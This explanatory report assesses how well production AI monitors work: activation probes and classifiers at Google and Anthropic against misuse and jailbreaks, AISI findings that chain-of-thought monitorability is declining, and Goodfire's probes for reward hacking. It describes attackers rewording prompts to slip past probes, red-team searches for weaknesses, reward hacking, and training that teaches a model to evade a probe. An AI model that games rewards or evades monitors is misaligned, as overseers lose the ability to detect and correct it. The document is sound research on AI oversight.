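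The weighted average hides large differences. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash. But when a language model had reworded the attacks to make them harder to detect, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. For a company that expects determined attackers, this result matters more than the average. The researchers chose this design after comparing test results, so its figures are probably slightly better than its true performance.

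The probe and Flash worked best together, with the probe classifying the clear cases, both harmful and harmless, and passing the uncertain ones to Flash. When the probe passed on about 8% of inputs, the pair made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap widely, however, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

Google now runs misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues call the deployment successful. But all the error rates above come from test sets. Some of those sets contain real user requests, but even they can't show how many alerts in daily use are correct or how attackers respond to the probes.

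### Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report figures from live traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their system is meant to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude's activations while Claude writes an answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the conversation. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

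Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real conversations but normally doesn't act on the scores. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The second classifier therefore cleared more than 99% of what the probe passed on.

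Even if every refusal was a mistake, the system wrongly refused only one query in 2,000. But the flag rate doesn't show how many of the 500 queries were harmful, or how many harmful queries got through.

Comparing the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for an earlier generation, as the researchers do, overstates the improvement. The 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which the older system refused about 19 extra conversations out of 5,000 sampled from Claude.ai. In the newer paper's own comparison, the last-generation system refused 0.073% of production traffic, and two of the systems without a probe refused less than the system with one.

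| System | Added computation (last generation = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe's clearest benefit is that it saves computation. In the system with two classifiers in sequence, the first used about 77% of the computation and passed about 10% of traffic to the second. The probe replaces the first classifier, uses almost no computation, and passes on 5.5%. Those two changes are enough to explain the whole saving, since 27.8 × 0.23 × 0.55 ≈ 3.5. The 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. If the last-generation system in the table added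 about the same amount, the new one adds less than 1%.

The evidence on security is weaker because the comparison rests on a single high-risk weakness. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system. The researchers counted a weakness as high-risk if one method of attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The red-teamers found one such weakness, and no attack succeeded on all eight questions. If the new system were no more secure than the last generation, there would be about a 15% chance of finding so few weaknesses in the attempts made on it. If it were no more secure than the two classifiers in sequence, the chance would be about 50%.

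The tests also differed in other ways, including the models that the systems protected and, in the later tests, the questions and payments. A lack of successful attacks doesn't prove that a system is secure. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did.

A separate experiment used about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming to test whether reading activations adds anything to reading text. Combining the Haiku classifier with a probe let fewer attacks through than combining it with a smaller text classifier, and used less compute. The probe's scores also correlated less with the text classifiers' scores than those did with each other, so the probe apparently detected something different. This is good evidence that a white-box tool can improve on a text-only system at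 a practical task. Part of the advantage may arise because the probe reads Claude Sonnet 4, which is larger than the text classifiers. On its own, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

### Monitors that translate activations into text

Lindsey says that the tools Anthropic uses in some of its production monitors to translate activations into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is consistent with published tests, in which NLAs often get details wrong. NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. At about 500 tokens per activation, a monitor that used an NLA on every token of an answer would generate about 500 times as much text as the answer contains. Using an NLA is therefore practical only on a small sample, or on cases already flagged by a monitor that needs less compute.

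A monitor that is too unreliable to use alone can still be useful alongside another. If the main monitor misses 20% of harmful cases and a second one catches 30% of those, the share missed falls to 14%. The second monitor adds much less if it mostly catches the same cases as the first. To measure how much it adds, Anthropic would have to count the confirmed harmful cases that only the second monitor flagged.

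### Why adoption is weak evidence

A company's decision to run a monitor does not prove that the monitor works. A probe costs so little to run that a company might reasonably keep it even if it rarely caught anything that other safeguards missed. The company may also want to show regulators or customers that it takes precautions. Companies seldom announce the tools they tried and dropped. Doctors have also adopted some tests, such as carrier screening for cystic fibrosis, without learning what the tests achieved.

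Adoption shows that a tool is feasible. Engineers have made it run fast enough, and the company finds the number of false alarms tolerable. Adoption is stronger evidence of benefit when the company gives something up to rely on the tool than when it adds an extra monitor that nobody relies on. In Anthropic's classifier system, for example, a conversation that the probe doesn't pass on never reaches the second classifier, so the second classifier can't catch what the probe misses. A company would be unwise to accept that risk without good evidence that the probe misses little.

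Companies also have a reason to adopt these monitors before there is good evidence for them, because the main alternative is getting weaker. That alternative is to have another language model read an agent's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

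Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives figures from AISI's tests with mathematics problems. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested could only solve problems that would take about six minutes at most.

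This result concerns what a model can do on mathematics problems, not how often it omits something important from its reasoning in ordinary use. It makes a working white-box monitor more valuable, but it isn't evidence that existing ones work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and says their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

### What a surveillance record should contain

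Developers could learn much more from monitors they already run if they kept the kind of record medicine keeps for tests in routine use. The table compares such a record with what the Google and Anthropic papers report.

| What to record | What it would show | Published so far |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, and how many reviewers confirm | The share of alerts worth acting on | Anthropic's flag rate for one month, without confirmed cases |
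| Harmful cases found by other means | What the monitor misses | Results from red-teaming and test sets |
| False alarms and reviewers' time | The cost of using the monitor | A ceiling on Anthropic's false refusals; Google's test-set rates |
| Results for each model version | Whether performance carries over | Anthropic's four systems, which protected different models |
| Repeated checks after retraining | Whether the readout has decayed | No results in either paper |
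| Outcomes with the monitor on and off | Whether the monitor helps | No results in either paper |

The first and third rows are easy to fill in. If reviewers spend five minutes on each of 500 alerts, they need about 42 hours. If they confirm 50 cases, that is 50 minutes of review per confirmed case. A developer can compare this with the time it takes to find cases in other ways.

Misses are harder to count because harmful conversations are so rare among unflagged ones that reviewers reading a random sample would probably find none. Finding none in 3,000 would still be compatible with a rate of one in 1,000, or 1,000 misses per million unflagged conversations. Reviewers can estimate the rate more efficiently by sampling heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold and lightly from the rest, then weighting the results to match real traffic.

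Developers can also estimate a monitor's sensitivity from cases found without it, such as through user reports or incident investigations. Suppose these sources turn up 40 harmful conversations in a month, and the monitor had flagged 30 of them. Its estimated sensitivity is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. If the monitor led to 80 confirmed cases in the same month, the true total is around 80 / 0.75, or 107. This method assumes that the monitor and the other sources find cases independently. If both mostly find the obvious ones, the monitor's real sensitivity is lower than the estimate.

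An overall average can hide a monitor's failure on a new model. If a monitor catches 90% of harmful cases on an old model that handles 80% of the traffic, but only 40% on the successor that handles the rest, its overall rate is still 80%. That rate will fall towards 40% as users move to the new model. Separate figures for each model would show the developer the problem before then.

Only the last row measures utility, and a developer can't easily fill it in, because switching off a safeguard against weapons for randomly chosen users could put people in danger. A shadow deployment is safer, and it shows which harmful conversations the new monitor would have caught that the existing safeguards missed. It can't show which users would give up and which would try something else once the monitor started refusing them. A developer could also leave every monitor running, randomly choose which reviewers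 see the readout from a new tool, and compare the two groups' accuracy and speed.

Randomisation is easier for monitors inside a laboratory, where the outcome is often a property of the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In tests on open models, the probes found cases that a monitor of the models' written reasoning had missed. Goodfire proposes using alerts from the probes to pause training runs and to find faulty tasks that engineers can repair. To test this, a developer could train two copies of a model, have engineers act on the alerts for only one of them, and use a method other than the probes to measure how often each copy cheats.

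Low base rates are less of a problem in monitoring for reward hacking than in searching for rare misuse. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three models and three benchmarks, though it used a broad definition that seems to include reasoning about hidden tests. If half of all runs involve cheating, 80% of the alerts from a mediocre probe with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity are correct.

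Developers have a legitimate reason not to publish everything, since detailed figures on what a monitor misses could help attackers. Outside evaluators could see the full record and publish a summary. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measures of AI development, including how well the company can oversee and stop the actions of AI agents on its own systems. The company also intends to let independent evaluators check such figures against internal data, which might make these summaries possible. A measure of oversight as a whole doesn't show what each tool contributes, but evaluators with that access could ask for each monitor's results separately.

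### Why training can spoil a readout

Any retraining can shift the activations that a probe reads, so developers have to test the probe again afterwards and refit it if necessary.

Training that penalises the model for a high probe score is more dangerous. A linear probe's score depends on a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, so many changes to the activations would lower it, and only some of them accompany better behaviour. If the bad behaviour still earns a reward on the task, training favours changes that keep the reward and lower the score. The score then no longer indicates the behaviour, although nobody intended this and the model need not be planning to hide it.

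The alerts alone can't reveal which kind of change has occurred. Leaving false alarms aside,

alert rate = rate of bad behaviour × sensitivity

Suppose that a model cheats on 10% of tasks and a probe catches 90% of the cheating, so it raises alerts on 9% of tasks. After training against the probe, alerts fall to 1%. This could mean either that the model now cheats on about 1.1% of tasks and the probe still catches 90% of the cheating, or that the model still cheats on 10% of tasks and the probe now catches only 10% of it.

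Written reasoning can decay in the same way, because it is also a readout that people use to monitor models. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the ability to monitor it as fragile. The brief also describes a difficult trade-off with process supervision, which rewards a model for good reasoning steps as well as good answers. This method might make models safer but may require training on the written reasoning. The brief leaves open the possibility that this is the right choice even if it weakens monitoring.

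The risk depends on how strongly the readout influences training. A penalty applied at every training step exerts far more pressure than a single choice between a few finished versions of a model. Repairing the faulty tasks a probe identifies, as Goodfire suggests, is also safer than penalising the probe's score, because it removes the reward for cheating on those tasks. Some pressure remains even then, because the model still earns rewards for cheating that the probe misses.

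Even if developers keep one monitor out of training, they still need to check it against new cases after each round of training. They have to find those cases without using that monitor, or they will collect only examples it can still detect.
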